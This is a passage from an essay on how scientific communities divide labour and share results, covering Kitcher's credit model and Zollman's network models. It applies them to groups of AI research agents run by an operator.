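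Combining different kinds of check seems more promising. A replication on new patients doesn't depend on the original data file, and a proof checker doesn't depend on a referee's patience. A journal could test its mix of checks by planting known errors in papers and counting how many go undetected.

### Why communities gain from disagreement

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled how scientists divide themselves between rival methods. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 70% chance of being the right one, and method B 30%. Each laboratory that uses the right method has a 50% chance of finding the structure.

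If all ten laboratories sensibly choose A, the more promising method, the field's chance of success is 70%. If six work on A and four on B, it is 97%. Kitcher argued that the desire for credit can produce a similar split. A laboratory working on A with nine others has only a 7% chance of getting the credit, but it would have a 15% chance alone on B. Laboratories that care only about credit would therefore keep switching until seven were on A and three on B, which gives the field a 96% chance of success.

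Ten agents that run on one model and are told to choose the best method might all choose method A. Their operator can fix this more easily than a research funder could, by assigning four of them to method B. Tang and Yang's results suggest that the operator should assign methods rather than just ask the agents to be original.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in models from 2007 and 2010 that a community can also agree too soon. His scientists choose between an old treatment and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. Each uses whichever looks better so far and learns from her own results and those her colleagues share with her. When everyone hears from everyone, the community settles faster but more often on the worse treatment. If the first trials of the new treatment go badly by chance, all the scientists abandon it at once and stop collecting the data that would correct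 the mistake.

Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Researchers who stubbornly hold on to unpopular theories can protect a field from such mistakes. But if they are very stubborn and rarely hear from each other, they may never agree.

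Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that slow communication helps mainly when a problem is hard, with small differences between the options and little data from each trial. On easier problems, sharing everything is faster and just as safe.

AI agents with a shared memory are an extreme case of Zollman's well-connected community, because every agent can read every result within seconds. On a hard problem, their operator could divide them into several groups and withhold each group's results from the others until that group had tested every serious alternative a minimum number of times. This would temporarily suspend Merton's norm of common ownership, which seems acceptable as long as every group eventually publishes all its results.
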